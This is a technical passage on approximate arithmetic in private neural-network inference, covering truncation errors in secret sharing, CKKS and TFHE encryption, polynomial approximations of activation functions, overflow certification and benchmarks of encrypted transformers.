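Exact homomorphic schemes also need noise, but they keep it separate from the message. With a modulus of one million and messages from 0 to 99, an exact scheme would store 42 as 420,000. Noise of 3 makes this 420,003, and decryption rounds to the nearest multiple of 10,000 to recover exactly 42. Four of the six digits only separate the message from the noise. Once the noise passes 5,000, decryption gives 43. Mann and colleagues note that noise beyond such a threshold can make the whole result wrong.

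Multiplying fractions in an exact scheme causes a larger problem, because the scheme keeps every digit of the product, including those that a fixed-point program would discard. Squaring a number four times in a row, starting with a scaling factor of 1,000, raises the scaling factor to 10^6, 10^12, 10^24 and then 10^48, so the message space needs 48 digits for the fraction alone. To drop digits between multiplications, the scheme must run a long calculation that extracts them under encryption.

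In CKKS, four squarings use four levels of three digits each, so about 15 digits are enough, plus a few for the integer part. Rescaling removes digits that noise has already corrupted. The remaining noise affects only the last digits, which rounding would have made unreliable anyway. CKKS therefore doesn't need a gap between message and noise or room for exact products, as long as the user accepts a slightly inaccurate result.

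### Truncating shares without sending messages

Secret sharing has no encryption noise, but it still needs truncation. In 2017, the private inference system SecureML introduced a truncation method that requires no communication, because each of the two parties divides its own share.

Suppose the parties work modulo 256 and want to divide 20 by 4. Their shares are 200 and 76, which add up to 276, or 20 modulo 256. The first party divides its share by 4 to get 50. The second subtracts its share from 256 to get 180, divides that by 4 to get 45, and subtracts the result from 256 to get 211. The new shares add up to 261, which is 5 modulo 256, the correct answer.

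The method fails if the same number is instead split so that both parties hold 10. The first party gets 2. The second computes 256 − 10 = 246, divides by 4, drops the fraction to get 61, and ends up with 256 − 61 = 195. The sum is 197, which represents −59.

This happens because the second party treats its share as a negative number. In the successful case, the parties calculate 200 − 180 = 20, and dividing both numbers by 4 gives 50 − 45 = 5. In the failed case, they calculate 10 − 246 = −236, which is 256 short of 20. Dividing by 4 reduces that shortfall to 64, so the result is 5 − 64 = −59.

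For the number 20, this happens when the first share is about 20 or less, or for roughly 8% of all possible shares. In general, a number x fails with a probability of about |x| / 2^l when the parties work modulo 2^l. If all numbers are smaller than 2^lx in absolute value, the usual bound is

probability of a large error ≤ 2^(lx + 1 − l).

With l = 64 and lx = 32, the chance of a large error is about 5 in 10 billion for each truncation. Over ten million truncations, the chance of at least one is about 0.5%.

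There is also a harmless error. Dividing 21 by 4 should give 5.25, but the parties get 5 with shares 201 and 76, and 6 with shares 200 and 77. Leaving aside the large errors, about a quarter of the ways to share 21 give 6 and the rest give 5, so the average is 5.25. The result is off by less than one unit in the last place, and these random errors tend to cancel over many sums.

### How rare is rare enough?

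A network performs so many truncations that even unlikely failures matter. In *Cheetah*, Huang, Lu and colleagues examined the settings of DELPHI, an earlier system with l = 41. On the data its developers used, each truncation had about a 1 in 524,000 chance of a large error. The first layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, needs about 800,000 truncations, so the chance of at least one large error in that layer alone is about 78%. Such an error can spread through the later layers and ruin the prediction.

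The simplest remedy is a larger modulus, since each extra bit halves the failure rate. A program may then have to use 64-bit integers even though all its values fit in 32 bits, which roughly doubles the data that the parties exchange.

Using fewer fractional bits also makes truncation fail less often. The paper on the Piranha framework recommended 26 fractional bits in 64-bit integers. A product then has 52 fractional bits before truncation, so the number 1 is stored as 2^52, and truncating it fails about once in 4,000 times. According to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, the later Bicoptor 2.0 paper identified this flaw, which Piranha's experiments had hidden because they did not use random values. The Bicoptor 2.0 paper suggested 15 fractional bits, with which truncating the number 1 fails about once in 17 billion times.

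Weight decay, a common training technique, can also make failures rarer, because it keeps weights small and truncation fails less often on small values. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ran it with local truncation in 32-bit integers. The network nearly matched its unencrypted accuracy when it was trained with weight decay and run with 6 fractional bits. Without weight decay, no number of fractional bits was enough to do so.

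### Paying for a better truncation

The parties can correct the errors by exchanging messages. To correct the large error, they have to find out whether their shares wrapped around, which amounts to comparing two private numbers. To correct the small one, they compare the remainders they dropped. Both comparisons use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages without revealing which one it chose or learning the other.

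CrypTFlow2 (2020) corrects both errors and so gives exact results. Truncation accounted for more than half of its communication, according to Huang and colleagues. *SIRNN* describes a more efficient exact method and a shortcut for cases where the result can move to a smaller modulus. In the example above, the wrong answer 197 and the right answer 5 differ by 192, a multiple of 64. If the parties continue modulo 64, both numbers are 5, so the large error disappears and the parties only need to correct the small one.

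*Cheetah* instead corrects the large error and leaves the small one. In extensive experiments, Huang and colleagues found that an error of one in the last place barely affected predictions, even in large networks.

The formulas in these papers give the following resource requirements for truncating one 32-bit number by 12 bits at the usual 128-bit security level.

| Method | Result | Bits exchanged |
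|---|---|---|
| SecureML | Off by at most one, with occasional large errors | 0 |
| CrypTFlow2 | Exact | 6,664 |
| SIRNN, same modulus | Exact | about 4,100 |
| SIRNN, smaller modulus | Exact, but only 20 bits long | about 1,700 |
| Cheetah, sign already known | Off by at most one | 416 |

Accepting the small error explains only part of Cheetah's sixteenfold saving over CrypTFlow2. The terms in CrypTFlow2's formula that depend on the number of dropped bits make up about a quarter of its total. Most of the rest of the saving comes from a newer form of oblivious transfer, which needs far less communication and would also reduce the communication in exact truncation.

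If both parties know the sign of the hidden number, they can check for wraparound using only two bits. Suppose they know that the number lies between 0 and 127. In the failed example, the first party's 10 was in the lower half of the range from 0 to 255, and the second party's 246 was in the upper half. When the hidden number is at most 127, this combination occurs only when the large error does, so the parties can detect the error from one private bit each and add the missing 64. They know the sign whenever truncation follows a ReLU, which never returns a negative number.

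Cheetah took less than 2.5 minutes and 2.3 gigabytes of communication for a complete run of ResNet50 over a long-distance network. It was about 5.6 times as fast as CrypTFlow2 and used about a thirteenth of the communication. Part of these gains came from a faster method for the linear layers.

Exact results are still useful for testing. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) offers a bit-exact variant, SecONNds-P, whose results match those of the same fixed-point network running without encryption. A developer can compare the two runs bit by bit, and any difference points to a bug or a fault. If one-unit errors are allowed, the developer has to decide which differences are normal. The standard version of SecONNds ran SqueezeNet, a small image network, in 2.8 seconds on a GPU, with 420 mebibytes of communication.

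### When exact truncation is faster

Counting bits for a single truncation can mislead, because a method that needs a larger modulus adds work to every other operation. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues compared methods on whole neural networks, using three parties on a fast connection with a 2-millisecond delay. They also tested a three-party truncation that, like Cheetah's, leaves only the small error. The table shows running times in seconds.

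| Truncation | ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 32 bits | ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 64 bits | VGG-16 on ImageNet, 32 bits | VGG-16 on ImageNet, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, with large errors | 5.07 | 8.12 | 8.16 | 19.28 |
| Off by at most one | 5.68 | 9.40 | 8.75 | 20.81 |
| Exact | 21.95 | 54.01 | 9.47 | 22.40 |

At equal bit lengths, local truncation is always the fastest. But it needed 64 bits to match the accuracy of the unencrypted networks, while the other two methods matched or nearly matched it with 32. On the large photographs of ImageNet, VGG-16, an older image network, takes 19.28 seconds with 64-bit local truncation and 9.47 seconds with 32-bit exact truncation. For ResNet50, exact truncation is slower even with 32 bits, at 21.95 seconds against 8.12 for local truncation with 64. ResNet50 has many more layers, so it probably spends more time waiting for the extra rounds of messages.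 Off-by-one truncation with 32 bits is the fastest accurate choice for both networks.

The ImageNet accuracy was measured on only 128 pictures, so a loss of a percentage point or two could go undetected, but local truncation at 32 bits lost much more than that. In a separate test of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 5 fractional bits, local truncation reached at most 18% accuracy, compared with about 81% for exact truncation and 82% for the unencrypted network.

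Off-by-one truncation also did badly in that test at first, scoring 51%, because some values no longer fitted into 32 bits. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues raised the score to 81% by changing average pooling, a layer that replaces small groups of values with their averages. The average of four values is their sum times 1/4. With 5 fractional bits, 1/4 is stored as 8, so the multiplication makes the sum eight times larger before truncation. Since 1/4 needs only 2 fractional bits, the parties can instead store it as 1 and truncate by 2 bits, which gives the same result without enlarging the sum.

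They also delayed some truncations until after the next ReLU. ReLU turns about half of the values, the negative ones, into zeros, and truncating a zero almost never goes wrong. The delay also lets the parties combine truncation with the messages that ReLU already requires. For exact truncation of VGG-16 on ImageNet, this cut total communication from 1,305 to 1,039 megabytes.

### Does the rounding break the security proof?

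According to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, Li and others argued that local truncation methods fail the standard definition of security. This may be surprising, because the parties exchange no messages during local truncation and so seem unable to learn anything from it.

That definition compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party, who collects the inputs, does the calculation and hands each participant a result. A protocol is secure if a program called a simulator, given only what one participant would have received from the trusted party, can imitate everything the participant sees in the real protocol. Nobody should be able to tell the imitation from the original, even with the other participant's result.

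Local truncation fails this test because the rounding depends on the shares. In the example of 21 divided by 4, the parties get 6 when the first share is a multiple of 4 and 5 otherwise. A trusted party who rounded 5.25 at random would return 6 a quarter of the time, regardless of the first share. Someone who sees both the first share and the result can therefore distinguish local truncation from the trusted party's rounding. The only extra information the first party gains is which way the result was rounded, but a proof that relies on the standard definition no longer holds.

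Two replies followed. Orca, a system, uses a truncation whose rounding does not reuse the randomness that hides the input. Santos and others kept the existing methods but changed the description of the trusted party, and they proved all the earlier methods secure relative to the new description. Which reply is better depends on whether a user accepts that description as an adequate account of what the parties may learn. In either case, the proof covers only what the parties learn, so the user still has to check that large errors are rare enough.

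Most of the systems above also assume that the parties follow the protocol. A party that cheats can use the rounding step to introduce errors of its choice. MaSTer, a truncation protocol designed to withstand cheating, still lets a dishonest party shift results by a limited amount with some chance of going undetected. Zbudila, Abidin and Preneel (2025) devised three ways to use such shifts to make a network misclassify its input. Even very small shifts can change the network's answer if they all push a score in the same direction.

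Approximation can also improve privacy. Exact private inference on quantised models has a proven trade-off between the data owner's privacy and the model owner's, in schemes whose security does not depend on hard mathematical problems. Deng and Raviv showed in 2023 that the parties can do better than this trade-off allows if they accept an approximate answer.

### Approximate multiplication in an exact scheme

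TFHE is a homomorphic encryption scheme that calculates exactly with bits and integers, and it bootstraps so often that noise never reaches the message. Training a network with it is difficult because training normally uses floating-point numbers. The fastest earlier method for exact floating-point arithmetic in TFHE took about 3 seconds for one 32-bit multiplication and more than 25 seconds for one division. In the 2026 paper *Training TFHE-Based Neural Networks with Approximated Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Nicoletti, Pittorino and colleagues made both operations approximate.

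Their multiplication builds on an earlier method called L-mul. Ignoring signs and powers of two, a floating-point product has the form

(1 + x)(1 + y) = 1 + x + y + xy,

where x and y are the fractions in the two mantissas. The expensive part is xy, which L-mul replaces with the constant 1/16. For 1.5 × 1.25, this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.8125 instead of 1.875, an error of 3.3%. The largest possible error is 7.28%. Because the exponent and mantissa sit next to each other in memory, the server can add both at once by treating each number as an integer. A multiplication thus becomes a few integer additions.

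The method fails when the product is close to zero. Floating-point formats store exponents with a fixed offset, 127 in this case, which the server must subtract once after adding two exponents. If the sum is below 127, the result wraps around to a huge number. Multiplying 10^−38 by 0.00005 should give almost zero, but unmodified L-mul gives 6.45 × 10^34. In one small network, the weights grew to about 10^37 and accuracy fell to 33%.

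Nicoletti and colleagues added two safeguards, which set the result to zero if either input is zero or if the exponents add up to less than 127. The server can't determine whether a safeguard applies, so it computes both possible results and selects one with an encrypted bit. With the safeguards, the same network reached 92.47%, compared with 91.64% for exact arithmetic.

Additions still had to be exact because their errors would build up across neurons. The multiplications for momentum also had to be exact. Momentum is a running average of past weight changes, and training multiplies it by the same coefficient at every step. When these multiplications were approximate, the errors compounded, and the training of ResNet-20, an image network with 273,000 weights, eventually diverged. Making 0.003% of all multiplications exact prevented this, and the network reached 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10,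 compared with 87.92% for exact arithmetic.

Nicoletti and colleagues trained only two tiny networks under encryption, both on 50 small images. One had 87 weights and took about 10 hours, and the other had 109 and took about 30 hours. For larger networks, they ran the same integer operations without encryption. This is a sound test of accuracy because TFHE computes exactly, and in the two encrypted runs every final weight was identical to its unencrypted counterpart. A similar test for CKKS would also have to simulate its noise.

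On a GPU, the approximate multiplication was 7.2 times as fast as the earlier exact method, which runs only on CPUs, and division was about 96 times as fast. Additions now take most of the time, so the estimated time saved on a typical layer is only about 65%. Encrypted training of ResNet-20 would still take about 24 million years on the same hardware.

For a network with 118,000 weights, Nicoletti and colleagues estimated that their TFHE method would take about 20,000 years and that HE-SecureNet, which uses CKKS for the linear layers and another scheme for the nonlinear ones, would take less than five days. They extrapolated both figures, and HE-SecureNet provides slightly weaker security (119 bits instead of 128), but these differences explain little of the more than millionfold gap. CKKS is faster mainly because it processes thousands of approximate numbers at once, while the TFHE method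 encrypts each number separately and calculates exactly on its bits.

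## Replacing activation functions with cheaper approximations

Once a private inference system can truncate, it can run a network's linear layers, but the activation functions between them are harder. Computing ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) requires determining whether x is negative without letting anyone see x.

With secret sharing, two parties can add and multiply hidden numbers quickly if they have prepared some random numbers in advance. But a ReLU needs the sign of a number, which depends on all the digits of both shares. Many systems compute the sign with a garbled circuit, in which one party turns a calculation into a chain of encrypted truth tables, one for each logic gate, and the other works through them without learning the intermediate values. *Circa* (Ghodsi, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports that each ReLU in DELPHI takes 17.2 kilobytes. The image network ResNet32 has about 303,000 ReLUs,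 so the user's computer has to store close to 5 gigabytes for one prediction, and it can't reuse the circuits for the next. The ReLUs also take most of the running time.

CKKS offers addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the numbers inside a ciphertext to other positions, but it has no comparison operation. Any formula built from additions and multiplications is a polynomial, and no polynomial equals ReLU, because a polynomial that is zero for every negative number is zero everywhere. Engineers who use CKKS therefore have to approximate ReLU.

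TFHE, the exact scheme from the previous section, can compute ReLU without error, but it handles numbers one at a time. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) reports that the best TFHE system needed 2,256 seconds to classify one small picture with a network of only a few layers.

### Squaring

CryptoNets, which Microsoft Research presented in 2016, was the first practical demonstration of a neural network running on encrypted data. It replaced the activation function with x², which takes only one multiplication to compute.

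Squaring makes values grow too fast for deep networks. Ignoring the weights, an input of 10 becomes 100 after one layer, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Errors grow too, so an input of 10.01 instead of 10 puts the result off by 0.2 after one layer and by 40 after two. Njungle and colleagues note that the early systems stayed shallow and reached limited accuracy.

DELPHI replaces some ReLUs with squares and keeps the rest. On ResNet32, this reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of only 1.2 and lowered accuracy by 1%.

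### Fitting a polynomial on an interval

A polynomial can follow ReLU closely on a limited interval. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best polynomial of degree two is

p(x) = x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16.

| x | ReLU(x) | p(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3.0625 | 3.0625 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | −0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0625 | 0.0625 |
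| 3 | 3 | 6.0625 | 3.0625 |
| 10 | 10 | 55.0625 | 45.0625 |

Inside the interval, the largest error is 1/16. The error reaches this size five times with alternating signs, which proves that no other polynomial of degree two has a smaller maximum error. The Remez algorithm finds the best polynomial of any given degree by adjusting the coefficients until the errors have this pattern.

The best quadratic approximation of ReLU on the interval from −r to r has an error of r/16, so the error grows in proportion to the interval's width. Because polynomials are smooth and ReLU has a corner at zero, doubling the degree only about halves the error. An error of 2^−12, or about 0.0002, on the interval from −1 to 1 requires a degree of about 570.

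The degree also determines how many CKKS levels the activation uses. Each level can at most double the degree, as when a server squares x to get x² and then squares that to get x⁴, so a polynomial of degree 100 needs at least seven levels.

### Repeating a short polynomial

Another method builds a high-degree polynomial by applying a short one several times. It starts from the formula

ReLU(x) = x × (1 + s(x)) / 2,

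where s(x) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The polynomial f(x) = (3x − x³)/2 pushes every number between −1 and 1, except zero, towards 1 or −1. Starting from 0.1, repeated use gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998.

Eight rounds amount to a polynomial of degree 3^8 = 6,561, but they take only 16 multiplications of encrypted numbers. The largest error in ReLU on the interval is about 0.005, a twelfth of the quadratic's error. Numbers close to zero are still far from 1 or −1 after eight rounds, but this does little harm because the formula multiplies s(x) by x, which keeps the error small when x is small. For x = 0.001, s(x) is about 0.026 instead of 1, so ReLU returns about 0.0005 instead of 0.001.

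Polynomial activations made deeper encrypted networks possible. Njungle and colleagues trace the progress on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 images. In 2022, a system with 91.31% accuracy took 2,271 seconds per image, and by 2023 another took 255. Their own system processes a batch of 512 images in about 76 minutes, an average of 8.86 seconds each.

### Retraining with the polynomial in place

Engineers can also replace ReLU with a crude polynomial and retrain the network. The weights adapt to the polynomial, so it doesn't have to resemble ReLU closely. A low degree saves levels in every layer, and engineers can keep the intervals narrow by penalising large values during training.

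Retraining requires suitable data and computing power, and the engineer has to repeat it for every model. For large language models, many developers prefer to keep the published weights. Even so, the survey *Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20% of the CKKS systems it examined run an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

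### Circa: a ReLU that is sometimes wrong

Systems based on secret sharing can compute the exact sign, but Circa, a method by Ghodsi and colleagues, avoids most of the overhead by allowing errors. It changes DELPHI's ReLU in three ways.

DELPHI's garbled circuit adds the two shares to reconstruct x, compares x with zero, selects either x or 0, and hides the result behind a new random number. Circa's circuit computes only the sign of x, as 1 or 0. The parties then multiply the sign by x outside the circuit, where multiplication needs few resources, and this step causes no errors.

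Circa also avoids reconstructing x. Suppose the parties work modulo 101 and the user has chosen the random number t = 30. The server holds x + t, which is 35 if x is 5 and 25 if x is −5. The circuit only has to check whether the server's number is larger than t.

This check fails when x + t wraps around. With t = 98 and x = 5, the sum is 103, or 2 modulo 101. Because 2 is smaller than 98, the circuit treats x as negative. Five of the 101 possible values of t cause this, so the probability is 5/101. In general, it is

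probability of a wrong sign = |x| / p,

where p is the modulus. Circa uses a p of about 2.1 billion, and most values in a network are tiny compared with that.

The largest saving comes from comparing only the leading digits. If the circuit ignores the last decimal digit, it compares 35 with 30 as 3 with 3 and finds a tie. Circa can treat ties as negative, so this ReLU returns 0 instead of 5. With t = 37, it compares 42 with 37 as 4 with 3 and gets the right answer. An x of 5 fails for half of all values of t, an x of 9 for a tenth, and an x of 10 or more never fails in this way. When the circuit drops k binary digits, the probability is

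probability of a false zero = (2^k − x) / 2^k for 0 ≤ x < 2^k.

Circa has two modes. The first treats ties as negative, which turns some small positive numbers into zero and leaves negative numbers unaffected. The second treats ties as positive, which lets some small negative numbers through and leaves positive numbers unaffected. Both modes worked, though the first was slightly better in the tests.

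A wrong sign makes the output 0 instead of x or x instead of 0, so the error is never larger than |x|. False zeros affect only small numbers, while wraparound can affect large ones but rarely does. Ghodsi and colleagues typically dropped 17 to 19 of the 31 bits. With 18 dropped, a number just large enough to avoid a false zero has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of a wrong sign. By contrast, the rare failures of local truncation described in the previous section can turn a small number into a huge one.

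The table shows the effect of each change for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

| Garbled circuit | Size per ReLU (kilobytes) | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ReLU | 17.2 | 11.05 |
| Sign only | about 12 | 9.83 |
| Sign without reconstructing x | about 9 | 8.15 |
| Leading digits only | about 3.7 | 4.15 |

Accuracy fell from 74.24% to 73.76%. In nine combinations of networks and datasets, Circa was 2.6 to 3.1 times as fast as the baseline and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The networks tolerated wrong results in up to about a tenth of their ReLUs. Ghodsi and colleagues also applied Circa to networks from which earlier researchers had already removed many ReLUs, and it still made them 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

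### Overflow events

A polynomial activation has no such limit on its error. The quadratic above returns 55 for an input of 10. Polynomials of higher degree are much worse outside the interval from −1 to 1. At 1.1, the quadratic is off by about 0.12, while a standard degree-119 approximation of ReLU reaches about 10^18.

Engineers usually choose the interval by running sample data through the network and recording the smallest and largest inputs to each activation. Kern and colleagues call it an overflow event when a later input falls outside that interval. The polynomial's huge output then enters every sum in the next layer that uses it. Once a value exceeds what the CKKS modulus can hold, it wraps around. Because CKKS spreads each number over all the coefficients of a ciphertext, one overflow can ruin thousands of other numbers. The server has only ciphertexts, so it can't detect the error,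 and the user finds out after decryption.

Kern and colleagues ran a sample of their overflowing digit images under real encryption, and every one produced an arithmetic failure, although small overshoots are sometimes harmless.

To find overflows, the researchers took ordinary inputs and searched for small changes that pushed the activations as far from the middle of their intervals as possible. For pictures of objects, they allowed rotations of up to 17 degrees and changes to each pixel of up to 15 out of 255 brightness steps. The results still looked like normal pictures.

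They chose the intervals from CIFAR-10 and searched on CIFAR10.1, a separate collection of similar pictures. After these changes, 46.7% of the pictures overflowed in the larger of two networks, limiting its accuracy to at most 53.3%, but only 0.1% overflowed in the smaller one. Without the changes, no picture overflowed in either network, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

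Overflows can occur without an attack. Kern and colleagues tested a network whose intervals were based on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, on unaltered digits from another collection, USPS, and 5.18% of them caused overflows. With small rotations, shifts and noise, the share rose to 12.3%.

### Certified ranges

Kern and colleagues prevent overflow by proving how large each value can become. For example, if inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b must lie between −1 and 2, so a polynomial fitted on that interval can never overflow. A program repeats this kind of reasoning throughout the network.

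For each activation, the program calculates an interval guaranteed to contain the input, fits a polynomial on that interval, and proves a bound on the polynomial's error. It then includes that error when it calculates the possible inputs to the next layer. Simple interval arithmetic would soon give very wide intervals because it treats the inputs to each sum as independent. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b always equals a, then 2a − b also lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2. The program therefore uses α-CROWN, a verification tool that tracks many of the dependencies between inputs.

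The guaranteed intervals are still wider than the range of values that normally occur, so the polynomials fit less well. Fitting a separate polynomial for each neuron, instead of one per layer, recovers much of the lost accuracy. It reduced the error bound by a factor of at least 4.7. Higher-degree polynomials also help, as these results for networks with the GELU activation show.

| Network | Degree | Original accuracy | Certified accuracy | Encrypted running time (seconds) |
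|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers | 119 | 98.93% | 98.93% | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 119 | 69.56% | 68.70% | 95 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 247 | 69.56% | 69.50% | 119 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 119 | 77.28% | 65.20% | 167 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 247 | 77.28% | 75.13% | 191 |

Preventing overflows lowered the larger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about two percentage points at the higher degree. With intervals based on samples, it kept its full accuracy of 77.28% on ordinary pictures, but nearly half the altered ones caused overflows.

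The certificate always rules out overflows, but it doesn't always guarantee the right answer. Kern and colleagues also prove a limit on how far approximation can move the scores. For the MNIST network, the limit is 0.0003, and encryption adds only about 10^−7, so by the half-margin rule, neither can change an answer with a margin above about 0.0006. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the limit is 18.64 even at degree 247, while the scores on the test pictures range from −14.7 to 20.3. This bound is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing about the answers, although accuracy on real pictures remains close to the original.

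### Why smooth functions are easier to fit

GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. It multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, so the output is almost x for large positive x and almost 0 for large negative x.

For smooth functions like GELU, each increase in the polynomial's degree divides the error by a roughly constant factor or more. In the MNIST network with polynomials of degree 119, the proven limit on the score error was 2.93 with ReLU and 0.0003 with GELU. GELU's advantage shrinks on wide intervals, where its smooth bend is such a small part of the curve that it looks almost like a corner. SiLU, another smooth function that many language models use, is easier to fit than ReLU but harder than GELU.

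With secret sharing, by contrast, ReLU is easier to compute than smooth functions. The parties can compare numbers, so they can use different polynomials on different parts of the range. ReLU needs only two pieces, 0 and x, while smooth functions need more. *EncFormer* (2026), for example, splits GELU at −2.7, 0 and 2.7.

*Compact* (Islam, Arora and colleagues, 2023) chooses the pieces according to where the inputs fall. Many networks normalise their values before each activation, and in one nine-layer network 99.73% of the inputs lay between −3 and 3. Compact fits this region closely and the rest coarsely. Its approximations ran two to five times as fast as those of NFGen, an earlier tool, with negligible loss of accuracy from either. Compact is less accurate for rare inputs, but its outer pieces can follow the function's straight tails, so their errors needn't become huge as a single polynomial's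 do.

### Softmax and normalisation under encryption

Transformers contain two further kinds of function that CKKS cannot compute directly, softmax and normalisation. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which determine how much each of the other tokens influences a given token. Each weight is e^(x_i) divided by the sum of e^(x_j) over all the scores. Normalisation layers rescale each token's values, which requires an inverse square root.

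Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, compute softmax in small steps. Their system, Themis, first divides all the scores by 2^k so that a polynomial can approximate the exponential on a narrow interval. It then undoes the division with the identity

softmax(2x)_i = softmax(x)_i² / Σ softmax(x)_j².

For the scores 2 and 0 with k = 1, halving gives 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 2.718 and 1. Their squares are 7.389 and 1, and dividing each square by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax of the original scores. Most layers need two such rounds, and the last layer needs five.

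Each round needs a division, which Themis replaces with a polynomial that approximates the inverse square root. A list of scores has only one sum, so this computationally heavy polynomial runs on far fewer numbers than the exponential does.

Ordinary programs subtract the largest score before taking exponentials, but finding the largest requires comparisons. Themis instead subtracts a fixed number that was at least as large as every score in sample data. If a user's text produces a score above that number, the polynomial's input can fall outside its intended interval.

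SiLU and the normalisation layers each use one polynomial. Fan and colleagues chose each polynomial's precision by adding random errors of increasing size to an unencrypted model. SiLU tolerated errors of up to 0.02 in this test, so they reduced the average degree of its polynomials from 64 to 23.

The polynomials raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, from 12.67 to 12.79, a larger increase than the 0.001 that the random-error test had allowed for. More accurate polynomials gave the same 12.79, so most of the increase must come from something else, perhaps the parts of softmax that were identical in both versions. Fan and colleagues measured these values without encryption and on only 1,016 tokens. They report a single test prompt under encryption, and all three runs gave the expected next token.

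Large values in a few channels are a problem here too, because one extreme value widens the interval for all the others. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces them with rotations similar to those that protect models against bit flips. It also puts a few fixed, public tokens before the prompt. Language models tend to produce extreme values at the start of a text, so these values occur at the added tokens instead of in the prompt. Neither method requires retraining.

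### How fast encrypted transformers are

The table compares recent systems, all based on CKKS. BERT-base is an older model with about 110 million weights that analyses text but doesn't write it. THOR (2025) was the first system to run all of BERT-base under CKKS on one GPU. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this faster. The times for the two Llama models cover only reading the prompt.

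| System | Model | Encrypted tokens | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 | 1 A100 | 602 seconds |
| MOAI | BERT-base | 128 | 1 H200 | 141 seconds (average over a batch) |
| TurboFHE | BERT-base | 128 | 1 A100 | 24.6 seconds |
| TurboFHE | BERT-base | 128 | 8 H100 | 4.94 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 seconds |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 seconds |
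| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 seconds |

Better software explains much of the progress. TurboFHE ran THOR's algorithm, with the same polynomials and encryption settings, 24.5 times as fast as THOR reported.

Generating text is slower than processing the prompt. Park and colleagues' system took 33 seconds to generate each token, so a 100-token answer would take 55 minutes. The system also assumes that only the end of the prompt is sensitive. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, which they consider impractical for many interactive uses.

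Accuracy on ordinary text is a smaller problem. In TurboFHE's run of Llama-3-8B, the final internal values had a relative error of 0.035%, less than a third of the error that low-precision arithmetic alone caused in Baek's experiments on GPT-2. Al Badawi and colleagues also found that approximations of unmodified models, from very small BERT models to Llama-3-8B, preserve high accuracy.

Powerformer also saves time by replacing BERT-base's nonlinear functions with simpler ones and retraining the model. It needed 5.74 minutes per input on one GPU. MOAI keeps the original functions and arranges the encrypted numbers so that the server needs fewer rotations. On the same hardware, this arrangement reduced THOR's time by 52.8% and Powerformer's by 55.7%. A developer can therefore speed up an unmodified model considerably before considering retraining.

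In these systems, activation functions no longer take most of the time. Themis takes 11.12 seconds to run a typical layer of Llama-3-8B, and about half of that is spent on linear operations. Allowing larger errors in the polynomials reduced the time for the functions they approximate from 0.49 to 0.23 seconds. Nonlinear functions also add time indirectly, because they use up levels and so require bootstrapping. You et al. found that the sequential bootstrapping in softmax and normalisation limits how much additional GPUs help.

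*GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) avoids polynomials by moving the encrypted numbers into TFHE for the nonlinear functions and back into CKKS for the linear ones. Its softmax runs about 17 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, but the nonlinear functions remain the bottleneck.

### Testing at the edge of the interval

An assessment of a polynomial network should first establish where its approximation intervals came from, and should not rely only on average accuracy on typical data. Themis takes the extreme values from sample data and widens the intervals by a factor of 1.2. Fan and colleagues compared two large text collections and found similar ranges in both, but state that this guarantees nothing for other inputs. Certification isn't yet an alternative for large language models. The largest network Kern and colleagues certified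 has about 10,300 neurons, while Llama-3-8B has 14,336 in the SiLU stage of each of its 32 layers.

An engineer can do most of the testing without encryption, by running the polynomial network on ordinary numbers and recording how close each activation comes to the ends of its interval. The test inputs should include data from other sources, as with the USPS digits, and inputs that a search program has altered to push activations towards those ends. The engineer can then run the most extreme cases under encryption to check that the CKKS noise doesn't push any activation outside its interval.

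For softmax, some of the extremes are known in advance. After the first round, the sum of the squared weights for n tokens is 1/n if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single token gets all the weight. Themis fits its polynomials to the narrower range seen in sample data, so a tester should look for prompts that come close to either extreme.

The number of separate inputs also matters. Fan and colleagues' 1,016 tokens came from eight pieces of text. If none of eight independent texts causes an overflow, the true share of texts that do could still be as high as 31%.

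## Returning a decrypted result without revealing the key

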